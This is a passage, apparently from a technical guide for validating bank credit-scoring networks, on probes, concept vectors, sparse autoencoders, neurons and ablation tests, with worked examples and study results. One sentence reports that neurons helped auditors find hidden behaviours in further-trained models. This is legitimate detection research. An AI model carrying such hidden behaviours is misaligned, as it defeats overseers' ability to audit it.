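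Some networks are much less sensitive to the seed than others. *UNMASK* (2026) examined a method meant to reduce a text classifier's reliance on shortcuts. With three seeds, the language model BERT scored 51.5, 72.1 and 79.7 percent on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. In the worst run, the method reversed the sign of four shortcut features. The related model RoBERTa had no reversals, and its scores had a standard deviation of only 0.16 points. An ordinary accuracy test would have caught BERT's worst run, so this problem is easier than the one D'Amour's team described. The seed can also affect some properties of a model more than others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three seeds, but the language and length of the model's written reasoning hardly changed.

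### Repeating the test after retraining

A driver finding therefore applies only to the trained network the validator tested. If the bank retrains the network, the validator should repeat the driver tests, even if the data, code and held-out accuracy are unchanged. The earlier estimate for income stability, 0.35 with an interval of 0.32 to 0.38, allows for variation between customers but not between training runs, so a retrained network's response could be 0.15 without contradicting it.

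A bank may want approval for the training procedure itself, so that it can retrain every month without a full review. That takes far more evidence than approving a single network. If ten independently trained networks all pass, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the procedure's failure rate is still 26 percent. Reducing that limit to 5 percent takes 59 passes in a row. For most banks, it will be cheaper to keep a fixed set of stress cases and run it on each new network before use.

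### How many cases are enough

Proxy-breaking cases work when the validator has a particular proxy in mind. A random sample can also reveal customers for whom an undocumented factor matters, but only if it is large enough to include them. If the factor matters for 1 percent of customers, the earlier formula for rare effects gives a sample size of ln(1/0.05)/0.01, or about 300, for a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. A sample of that size will include three on average.

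Whether the validator notices depends on the test. Suppose the factor is region, and changing it adds 0.2 to the log-odds of the affected customers. If the validator edits the region in all 300 accounts and checks each result, the change for each affected customer will exceed the tolerance of 0.05. But the average change will be about 0.002, so reporting only the average will hide the effect. If the validator does not edit region, the affected customers will look like any others. Comparing their scores with actual defaults will not help much, because three customers are too few to show that a predicted probability is wrong.

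The required sample grows if the test can miss affected customers or if the validator needs to see several to recognise a pattern. If the test detects an affected customer only one time in five, the validator needs about 1,500 customers for a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one. If recognising a pattern takes five affected customers, the same chance requires about 915 customers, even when the test detects every affected one.

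Small subgroups cause the same difficulty. In the 2020 study's test of skin-condition models, one skin-type group had only 109 cases, too few to judge. An accuracy of 70 percent measured on 109 cases has a margin of error of almost 9 percentage points. When the validator knows which group matters, sampling that group directly is better. In the payroll example, a random sample of 300 of the bank's customers would include only about 15 exceptions, but the validator could instead select 300 exceptions from the records. The result would describe only the exceptions, so the validator would have to weight it by their 5 percent share before drawing conclusions about the whole portfolio.

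## Finding where the network represents a driver

Edits and stress tests cannot fully confirm that a network represents income stability itself. A validator who has the network's weights can also look for an internal feature that corresponds to this driver, such as a single neuron or a direction in one layer's activation space. The validator must then alter any candidate feature to learn whether the score depends on it.

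### Training a linear probe

A probe is a simple model that learns to read a concept from a network's internal activity. In the lending case, the validator could build one as follows:

1. Calculate the CV of each customer's monthly income. Label customers below 0.10 as stable and those above 0.20 as unstable, and take equal numbers of each, so that guessing gives 50 percent.
2. Run the accounts through the network and save the activations h of one layer.
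3. On one group of customers, fit the weights w and the constant b in P(unstable) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)).
4. Repeat this for every layer, and use a second group of customers to choose the layer.
5. Measure the chosen probe's accuracy on a third group.
6. Train the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels, and compare the two accuracies.

The separate groups matter because a linear probe on a layer with 512 neurons, for example, has 513 adjustable numbers, which is generally enough to fit any labels for 513 customers perfectly. Choosing the best of a dozen layers also inflates the chosen layer's measured accuracy, so the final accuracy has to be measured on customers who weren't used to fit the probes or choose the layer.

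If the probe reads income stability correctly for 88 percent of the third group, some of that accuracy may come from the probe's capacity to memorise, which the control task measures. The validator tosses one coin for each employer and gives that label to all of the employer's staff. A probe can then beat 50 percent only by recognising employers from traces that their names leave in the activations. Tossing a coin for each customer would not work, because no probe can predict a new customer's toss, and its accuracy would always be about 50 percent.

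In the lending case, the probe reaches 61 percent on this task. The difference is called selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels = 88 − 61 = 27 points

With 1,000 customers in the third group, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points. The validator should also repeat the coin tosses several times, since a single set of labels may happen to be easy.

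### The 2019 result and its critics

The method comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), who introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Researchers were then training probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, and reporting very high accuracy. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence. They compared linear probes with small neural networks that had one hidden layer:

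| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe was hardly more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it learned nonsense labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so its 97.3 percent accuracy was weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit what probes can learn, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

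The control also changed which layer looked better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes might be more accurate on the first layer because it makes individual words easier to identify.

Other researchers agreed that a baseline was needed but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task may look nothing like real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes were substantially less accurate on the control task when their input came from a network with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the layer as well as on the probe. If selectivity rises from one layer of the lending network to the next, the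 later layer may represent stability more clearly, or it may only have lost information about the employers' names.

A more demanding control preserves a shortcut the probe could use and removes any other link between states and labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to classify internal states by whether they recovered or failed. Success rates differed between positions, so a probe could have done well just by identifying a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

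The lending version would shuffle the stability labels among customers of the same employer. Several other baselines are cheap once the probe exists:

| Train the same kind of probe on | What accuracy near 88% would suggest |
|---|---|
| Stability labels shuffled within each employer | The original probe may mostly be recognising employers |
| The raw input instead of the layer | Stability was easy to read before the network processed anything |
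| The same layer in a copy with random weights | Training did not create the representation |
| The final score alone | The original probe may be reading estimated risk |

The comparison with raw input follows Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025). In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, they propose that a representation counts as learned only if an equally simple function cannot read it from the input. They note that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of geography, so finding such a map inside a language model does not prove that the model learned it in this sense.

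### Information that the network does not use

Even a perfect probe cannot establish that a driver affects the score. Suppose one layer has two neurons, where h₁ equals the CV of income and h₂ the number of missed payments, and the network computes

log-odds = −3 + 0.4h₂.

A probe on this layer would read income stability from h₁ without error, even though the score never depends on it. Li and colleagues use the same construction to argue that a representation needs a separate causal test.

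Trained networks can carry information that doesn't help with their task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) built synthetic tasks in which one property was random noise, irrelevant to the answer. Probes still read the property from the trained network considerably more often than chance. Networks with smaller internal representations carried less of it, so a compact scoring network may be less prone to this than a large language model.

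*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how one team removed parts of speech and other properties from a model's representations. The team found that removing a property that a probe could detect accurately did not always reduce performance much. Another team, however, concluded that probes can identify features that a model uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions can then test.

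A probe may also detect a proxy for the driver rather than the driver itself. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested a representation that did not contain the concept being probed. When the concept was unrelated to the network's main task, the probe's accuracy was about 50 percent, which is chance level. Its accuracy rose as the concept and the task became more correlated in the data, even though the concept was still absent from the representation.

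In the lending case, suppose a payroll label appears on the deposits of 88 percent of stable customers and 12 percent of unstable ones. A probe could then reach 88 percent accuracy on a layer that represented only the label. The employer coin tosses would not reveal this, because a probe that reads the label would do poorly on them and so appear selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but high selectivity would not establish that here.

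Testing the probe on stable customers without the label and unstable customers with it can separate the two explanations, because a probe that relies on the label will be wrong about nearly all of them. On the edited accounts from the earlier tests, the probe's prediction should change when only the CV rises from 0.05 to 0.25 and stay the same when only the region changes.

Low probe accuracy is also ambiguous, because a network may represent a concept in a form that no single direction captures, such as a ring for the days of the week. A validator who finds nothing with a linear probe can try a small neural probe with the same controls, but should not report that the network lacks the concept.

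### Concept vectors and their derivatives

The probe's weights point in the direction in which activations move as the probe becomes more confident that income is unstable. Dividing w by its length gives a concept vector v of length 1. Let g(h) be the log-odds that the rest of the network computes from the layer's activations. The directional derivative

∇g(h)·v = the limit of [g(h + εv) − g(h)]/ε as ε shrinks to zero

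measures how fast the log-odds rise as the activations move along v. This carries the sensitivity test over from a named column to a learned feature. Google researchers published the approach in 2018 as Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV.

One backward pass gives the gradient ∇g(h), which lists the slope of the log-odds with respect to each neuron in the layer. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and a customer's gradient is (0.5, −0.1), the derivative along v is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. The TCAV score is the share of cases with a positive derivative. It suits a claim about the direction of an effect, but it discards the effect's size. A score of 1 could mean that the log-odds rise steeply for every customer or that they barely rise.

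To check a documented size, the validator also needs to know how far a standard fall in stability moves the activations along v, and can measure this using the edited accounts. If the average distance is 1.6 and the average derivative is 0.22, the predicted effect is 1.6 × 0.22, or about 0.35, which matches the edits' effect on the score. A prediction of 0.05 would suggest that most of the effect comes through other directions, or that the derivative changes over that distance.

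The result depends heavily on which examples define the concept. Suppose one neuron in a layer measures how uneven income is, and another is active when deposits have no payroll label. The log-odds rise by 0.5 for each unit of the second neuron and do not depend on the first. The validator contrasts unstable customers with salaried staff who have stable incomes and a payroll label, and takes the difference between the two groups' average activations as the concept vector:

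| Examples of unstable income | Concept vector | Directional derivative | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers without a payroll label | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.35 | 1 |
| Sales staff with a payroll label and uneven commission | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The same network passes with one set of examples and fails with the other. Edited accounts make better examples because the two versions of an account differ only in what the editor changed. Averaging h(CV = 0.25) − h(CV = 0.05) over many pairs gives a direction that is unlikely to reflect differences in employers or payroll labels. The validator should repeat the calculation on different samples of accounts and on randomly divided groups. The random groups show how large a derivative can arise by chance, which can be large, as it was with Eftekharizadeh's scrambled labels.

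Hewitt (2026) reports in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a single direction can steer a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how far the activations move along it. Two directions that each steer well for one task can also add up to a direction that steers for an unrelated one. The slope at the starting point may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a larger movement. However, Hewitt trained the directions to have these effects, so the result does not show that ordinary concept vectors behave this way.

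### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors require a concept to look for, so they are little help with an undocumented driver that nobody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, because it finds candidate features by learning to rebuild a layer's activations from a few of them at a time. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) give the standard equations in their overview *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. With h again standing for the layer's activations, z for the features and ĥ for the rebuilt activations, they are:

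encoder: z = max(0, W_enc·h + b_enc)

decoder: ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

loss: L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|

The encoder turns the activations into a longer list of features and sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the decoder adds up these directions, each weighted by the value of its feature. The loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and, with a weight of λ, the total strength of the features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

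In the earlier example of three features sharing two neurons, the direction for a missed payment was (1, 0) and the direction for irregular income was (−0.5, 0.87). If the autoencoder uses these true directions, along with the third feature's, in both its encoder and its decoder, it perfectly rebuilds the activations for a missed payment alone. When irregular income occurs as well, the encoder again measures each of the two features at only half its strength, so the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43) instead of (0.5, 0.87), with a squared error of 0.25.

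The penalty on features also explains a fault called absorption. Suppose seasonal workers always have irregular incomes, and the network represents seasonal work and irregular income as two perpendicular directions. Suppose also that all decoder directions have length 1. If the autoencoder has one feature for each, a seasonal worker's account activates both at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. The autoencoder can instead learn a combined feature that points halfway between them, which reconstructs the same activations at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the irregular-income feature stays at zero for seasonal workers. A validator who relied on the irregular-income feature would wrongly conclude that the network does not represent these workers' irregular income.

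Larger autoencoders also tend to split a concept into narrower features, perhaps one for freelance income, one for commission and one for overtime. Altering only one of them would understate the driver's effect. Cirillo and colleagues point out that an autoencoder is not guaranteed to learn the feature someone wants to study at all.

### Labels, and how reliably features fire

Features don come with names, so researchers usually collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. Another language model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and the accuracy of its predictions is the feature's interpretability score. Because the description is based only on texts where the feature was active, a feature that is active only for some freelancers with irregular incomes could be labeled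 "irregular income" and get a good score.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often a feature activates on text similar to passages that already activate it. For each feature, they collected 15 short activating passages and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones, without giving the model a description of the feature. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

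Their main test used an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 features and kept the 2,061 that were common enough to study and still active on shortened passages. Most scored well on sensitivity, but of the 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those were at 0.2 or below.

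Raters who did not know where the passages came from then compared 62 new passages that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's original examples. They judged 79 percent indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83 percent for passages that did activate the feature. Most of the failures were therefore due to flaws in the features, not in the model's writing.

Average sensitivity fell as autoencoders got larger, from 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The decline appeared in all seven types of autoencoder that Tian and colleagues tested. A larger autoencoder therefore has more room for a narrow driver, but its features miss more cases. The averages may also overstate sensitivity, since the filter removed 79 percent of the features in the largest autoencoders, including all the rare ones.

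High sensitivity would not be enough for a validator, because sensitivity compares a feature with its own examples rather than with the documented driver. A freelance-income feature could have a sensitivity of 1 and still miss everyone on commission. For each type of employment, the validator can use the CV to calculate what share of customers with unstable income activate the feature, and what share of customers who activate it have unstable income.

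### Reading the neurons directly

The case for sparse autoencoders rested on the belief that individual neurons mix too many concepts to be worth studying. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". The 2026 work on neurons described earlier challenges that belief. This matters to validators because neurons are parts of the network itself, so studying them requires no second network and introduces no reconstruction error.

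Arora and colleagues compared the two approaches on a grammar test in which Llama 3.1 8B had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb when every other neuron stayed at its average value. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because researchers measured them after the layer had mixed their outputs. Measuring them before this step made the sets of neurons about 100 times smaller. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They acknowledge that a reasonably complete set is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

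Cammarata argues that much of the apparent mixing in older networks came from flaws in their design. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model behind the cat-and-car example, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also thinks that many neurons that seem mixed started with one idea and expanded from it. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

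Neuron descriptions also predict behaviour fairly well. Tigges and colleagues found that a language model given only a description could judge with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, when the alternatives were random text. That is an easy comparison, however. A validator would need to know whether a description separates irregular income from low income, which is much harder.

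Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Recalling a fact involves many neurons, but these usually represent related concepts, so a person can still read the fact from them. Shone and Dunlap's companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tried neurons as detectors of harmful text. Neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

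According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of leading models' internal workings.

A more specific objection is that the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues came from one model, so they don't show how sparsity changes with scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added prediction error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so the largest model still had far more neurons to read.

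The two sides may also be describing different parts of a network. Linsefors (2026) expects no superposition in transformer MLP neurons but thinks features share space in the residual stream, the running total passed from layer to layer. If that is right, a validator could read neurons one at a time but would still need probes or autoencoders for the residual stream.

### What this changes for a validator

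For a documented driver, a linear probe is still the better starting point, because the validator can calculate the labels and because trained classifiers usually detect a concept better than single neurons. Neurons are more useful for finding undocumented drivers. The validator can multiply each neuron's activation by the derivative of the log-odds with respect to it, list the neurons with the largest products and examine the accounts that activate them most. In the small network with one neuron, every such account would have utilisation and a debt ratio that add up to more than 1, which would lead the validator directly to combined strain. In the lending network, a neuron that is active mainly for shops in one region would be a reason to test region as a driver.

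Searching many neurons also produces false matches. If a validator compares 4,000 neurons with income stability across 200 accounts, the strongest correlation will typically be about 0.26 even if none of the neurons is related to stability. Searching a long list of autoencoder features carries the same risk. The validator should choose candidates using one set of accounts and check them on another before altering them.

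## Removing or replacing an internal feature and measuring the output

A direction that tracks income stability is only a candidate driver until the validator has tested whether changing it affects the output. The validator runs an account through the network, changes the direction's value at one layer, lets the remaining layers finish the calculation, and compares the log-odds of default with those from an unaltered run. The result can depend heavily on how the validator makes the change.

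### Ways to alter a direction

As before, h stands for a layer's activations, v for the concept vector of length 1, and g(h) for the log-odds that the rest of the network computes. The product v·h is the direction's current value. To set it to c without changing anything perpendicular to v, the validator replaces h with

h′ = h + (c − v·h)v

and measures g(h′) − g(h). The procedures differ mainly in the choice of c:

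| Procedure | New value c | What it tests | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Whether the score changes without the feature | Zero means that the feature is absent |
| Mean ablation | The average over customers | Whether the score needs this customer's own value | The average is a value that real customers have |
| Resampling | The value of a randomly chosen customer | The same, using only values that occur | The borrowed value is plausible alongside the rest of h |
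| Activation patching | The value from an edited version of the same account | Whether the effect of the edit passes through v | The two versions differ only in the driver |
| Steering | v·h + α | Whether the score moves in the documented direction | The shift α stays within the normal range |

For example, let h be (3, 1) and v be (0.6, 0.8), so the direction's value is 2.6. Setting it to zero gives (1.44, −1.08). If these neurons use the function max(0, x), the second activation can't be negative, so the rest of the network receives an input that no account could produce. Setting the value to a customer average of 2 gives (2.64, 0.52), which is more plausible. But an average can also be unrealistic. If half the customers have a value of 0 and half have 4, no customer has the average value of 2.

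Removing one direction may leave the concept readable from others. To erase it more fully, the validator can fit a probe, remove its direction, fit another probe to what remains, and repeat until new probes do no better than chance. With k perpendicular directions and average values mᵢ, the altered activations are

h′ = h − Σ (vᵢ·h − mᵢ)vᵢ

This assumes that linear probes can find everything the network uses. Removing each further direction erases more unrelated information, and if a probe has learned the payroll label, removing its directions will erase the label instead of income stability. A fair control is to remove the same number of directions, fitted in the same way to scrambled labels.

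To test a sparse autoencoder feature, the validator changes its value from zⱼ to c and decodes the result. Decoding alters the activations slightly even if no feature has changed, so the right baseline is a reconstruction with all features unchanged. Alternatively, the validator can add only the difference, (c − zⱼ)dⱼ, to the original activations, where dⱼ is the feature's column in the decoder.

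### A protocol with matched controls

Any of these changes might move the score simply by disturbing the network. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) shows how to allow for this. It examines a network that processes events from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that records flashes of light caused by neutrinos. The network condenses each event into 256 numbers, which a small output module uses to estimate the direction the neutrino came from.

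They trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the condensed events. One feature was active for bright events with little noise, and it separated them from dim, noisy events with an AUC of 0.91. They tested its effect as follows:

1. Divide a million simulated events into five sets, so that the events used to find the feature are not used to test its effect.
2. Remove the feature by setting it to zero, then decode and run the output module.
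3. Write the feature by giving it the value it has in an event of the opposite kind.
4. Rescale the feature by a range of factors.
5. Repeat the removal with 20 control features that are active about equally often. For writing, put the same borrowed values into control features.
6. Apply thresholds fixed in advance.

If T is the effect of altering the feature, its distance from the controls is

(T − mean effect of the controls) / standard deviation of the controls

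A feature counted as a cause of the direction estimate only if removing or replacing it raised the error by at least 0.05 degrees, it scored at least 2 on this measure, and the rise was specific to the kind of event it represents. With 20 controls, a candidate equivalent to them still has a 1 in 21 chance of showing the largest effect, so a validator might want more.

Removing the bright-event feature raised the direction error by 0.034 degrees, about the same as the 0.024 degrees for the controls. Replacing all 256 numbers with their averages moved the estimated direction by 56 degrees. Writing the feature also had no effect. To check whether other features carried the same information, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues removed a family of 194 features that were more active in cleaner events, again with almost no effect. They repeated this with three more autoencoders, and two gave the same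 result. In the third, the estimates changed by about 10 degrees because the family included a feature needed for accurate reconstruction.

The controls for the large family were less useful. Removing comparable sets of 194 features typically raised the error by 8 or 9 degrees, so a real effect of 5 degrees would have failed the test. The observed effect was −0.02 degrees, so the conclusion stands, but a validator should check that removing the controls doesn't raise the error enough to hide a real effect.

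The researchers then trained a second output module on the same 256 numbers to predict the size of the direction error. This module did depend on the bright-event feature. Removing the feature multiplied the predicted value of 1 plus the error in degrees by about 1.36, and the feature passed the test in all four autoencoders. A finding about an internal feature therefore applies only to the output tested, so if a bank's network estimates both the probability of default and the loss after a default, each output needs its own test.

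Rescaling also showed that a large effect from removing a feature was not strong evidence that brightness drives the estimate. The feature's average value rose with brightness, and removing it increased the direction error by 15.0 degrees for bright, clean events and 10.9 degrees for dim ones. But increasing the feature also raised the error, which was lowest at the feature's normal value. The output module worked best when the feature was near that value and did not treat a higher value as more brightness. Similarly, if moving the network's internal state either way along a stability direction raises estimated risk, the result does not support a driver documented as affecting risk in only one direction.

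### Features that match but never become active

An ablation can also have no effect because the feature was already at zero. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested this on a small artificial network whose correct features were known. The network compressed 32 input features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained two autoencoders on it, one good and one deliberately poor, and matched each of the 22 features to the autoencoder feature with the most similar direction.

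In the poor autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched features (77 percent) never became active when the corresponding input feature was present. The abstract says these features had passed the usual similarity threshold of 0.90, but the count covers all 22 matches, most of which had not passed. In a rerun that counted only features above the threshold, 3 of 18 were inactive in the poor autoencoder. The good autoencoder had 2 inactive features out of 22 in both runs, with similarities above 0.999.

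The near-perfect matches failed because the network used the same dimension for more than one driver. Suppose it represents irregular income along v and long service with one employer along −v. An autoencoder may learn a single feature for this line. Since its encoder turns negative values into zero, the feature activates for irregular income but never for long service. A similarity score that ignores the sign still counts the feature as a match for both.

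Bal found five such cases across the two autoencoders in the rerun. In each, removing the feature had no effect on the input feature at the negative end, but forcing the removed feature to a negative value instead moved that input feature's output 143 to 310 times as much as the average of the other outputs. A validator who tried only removal would have missed a direction that could control the output.

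Bal also matched autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, to 83 concepts. Only 7 matches passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and 1 of the 7 was inactive. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate, and the figures from the artificial network come from a single training run of each autoencoder. Still, checking for inactivity takes little compute, so before removing a feature, the validator should count how often it is active on accounts where the driver is present. If it is never active on them, removing it provides no evidence about the network, and the validator should alter the direction in h instead.

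### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Even an active, correctly located direction may have a strong effect in one case and none in another. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain this for language models by splitting the effect of a small movement along v into three factors:

effect ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

The vector r has a 1 for each word that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other word. Jv lists how fast each word's score, before conversion to a probability, changes as the activations move along v. The standard deviations σ and the correlation are both weighted by each word's current probability.

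The first factor, capacity, measures how much the movement changes the output. The second, responsiveness, is small if the concept's words are very unlikely or already almost certain. The third, alignment, measures whether the change favours those words over others.

When the only outcomes are default and no default, the factors are |a|·√(p(1 − p)), √(p(1 − p)) and the sign of a, where p is the probability of default and a is the slope of the log-odds along v. Their product is a·p(1 − p), the ordinary slope of the probability. A movement that adds 0.4 to the log-odds therefore raises a 2 percent probability of default by about 1 percentage point and a 30 percent probability by about 9. If the validator measures the effect in log-odds, it depends only on the slope a and not on responsiveness.

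Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four language models, using 16,000 text passages. They compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84 percent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent. When alignment was low, steering could make the concept's words less likely.

In one example, the model read that box A was blue and box B was green, and then had to give box A's colour. The researchers moved the activations towards "green" at different positions in the text. The last position had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but its alignment was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The predicted effect was therefore 3.2 times as large at the word "green" as at the last position.

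Probes often find directions with little capacity, since a probe only has to detect the concept. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions with high capacity, the median steering score improved by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. If a probe's direction has no effect in the lending network, the validator can try the average difference between paired accounts before concluding that the layer does not matter. The slope a can vary between customers, so the test accounts should cover the portfolio.

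### Two studies of financial models

Financial applications are still rare, and the two examples here have important limits. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, used activation patching, which they call attribution patching, on GPT-2 Small. They wrote short statements about finance, each in a correct and an incorrect version. They copied the activity of one attention head at a time from the correct run into the incorrect one and measured how far the model's output shifted towards the correct word. Of the 144 heads, those with the strongest positive effects were mainly in layers 8 and 10, while some in layer 9 had negative effects.

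This patching locates heads that affect the answer, but not heads that represent a financial driver. In the example given in full, both versions describe a company whose revenue grows steadily and differ only in whether the sentence ends by predicting that the stock price will increase or decrease, so patching cannot show where the model represents revenue growth. A test of that driver would compare prompts with growing and shrinking revenue, end each one before the final word, and compare the model's scores for "increase" and "decrease". It would also need a control pair that differs only in something irrelevant, such as the company's name.

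Tatsat and Shater also describe steering with an autoencoder, which adds a change Δz to its features before decoding:

x̂ = W_dec(z + Δz)

Steering of this kind can show that a feature can change the output, but it does not establish that the feature normally does so, especially if Δz is larger than any change that occurs in real inputs.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, studied a network closer to a bank's scoring model. It was a six-layer Mamba network, a type that processes a sequence step by step and updates an internal state, and it forecast five-day stock returns from about 21 years of daily data. An autoencoder on the last layer had 1,024 features, of which 67 were ever active. Removing the active features raised the forecasts' mean squared error by 0.122, while removing the same number of random features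 raised it by only 0.000019.

The control was weak, so the contrast is less decisive than it looks. A random draw of 67 from all 1,024 features would include only about 4 active ones, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. A matched control would remove features that are active about as often as the ones being tested.

The size of the increase is also suspicious. The network had an R² of about −0.008, so its forecasts were slightly worse than always predicting the average return, and losing information could hardly make them worse. Yet the increase was about 66 times the network's normal error of 0.0018, so the removal must have pushed the forecasts far from sensible values. Roy and colleagues conclude only that the features connect to the output. An attempt to rebuild the forecasts from the active features alone also failed.

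An earlier version of the paper reported that some features were specific to falling markets by a ratio of 14 to 1. This claim was later withdrawn, along with several others. Those features were chosen because their activity differed between market conditions. When features were chosen by variance instead, removing them had nearly the same effect on the network's internal activity in falling, flat and rising markets. Validators should avoid choosing a feature by the same labels they then use to show that its effect is specific.

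### When later layers compensate

In the earlier example of redundant drivers, removing either factor left the score unchanged. A network can produce the same result by compensating in a later layer. Suppose neurons a and b both equal 1 for customers with unstable incomes and 0 for the rest. A later neuron computes r = max(0, b − a), and

log-odds = −3 + 0.4a + 0.4r.

For a customer with an unstable income, the tests give:

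| Change | a | r | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | −2.6 |
| Remove a | 0 | 1 | −2.6 |
| Remove a and hold r at its original value | 0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Remove a and b | 0 | 0 | −3.0 |

When *a* is removed alone, it appears to have no role, although it contributed the whole 0.4 in the unaltered run. The validator can reveal this contribution by holding later components at their original values or by removing suspected substitutes together, as Bonnet-Guerrini's team did with families of features. The team also altered the output module's only input, so the missing information could not reach the module by another route.

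A drawback of holding r at zero is that the network never produces the combination a = 0, b = 1 and r = 0 on its own. Removing a and letting the network respond shows whether the network can produce the score without a, while holding r fixed shows what a contributed in the original run. Compensation matters if the documentation claims that a particular internal feature raises the score. It doesn't matter if the documentation claims only that unstable income raises the score, because the effect of editing the account already includes every layer's response.

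### States the network never produces

An intervention can also change the output merely because it creates activations unlike any the network produces naturally. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports such activations with all three common methods it examined: adding an average difference, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and replacing a direction found by a search.

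Replacing part of an activation with a value from another real activation can still produce a combination that does not occur naturally. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre.

The same paper has a small network in which this produces a false confirmation. Its score is the sum of three neurons, and a score above zero means class A. Natural cases from class A activate the first or second neuron, and natural cases from class B activate none. The researchers added the average difference between the classes to the two class B cases:

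| Case | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first case, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second case, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

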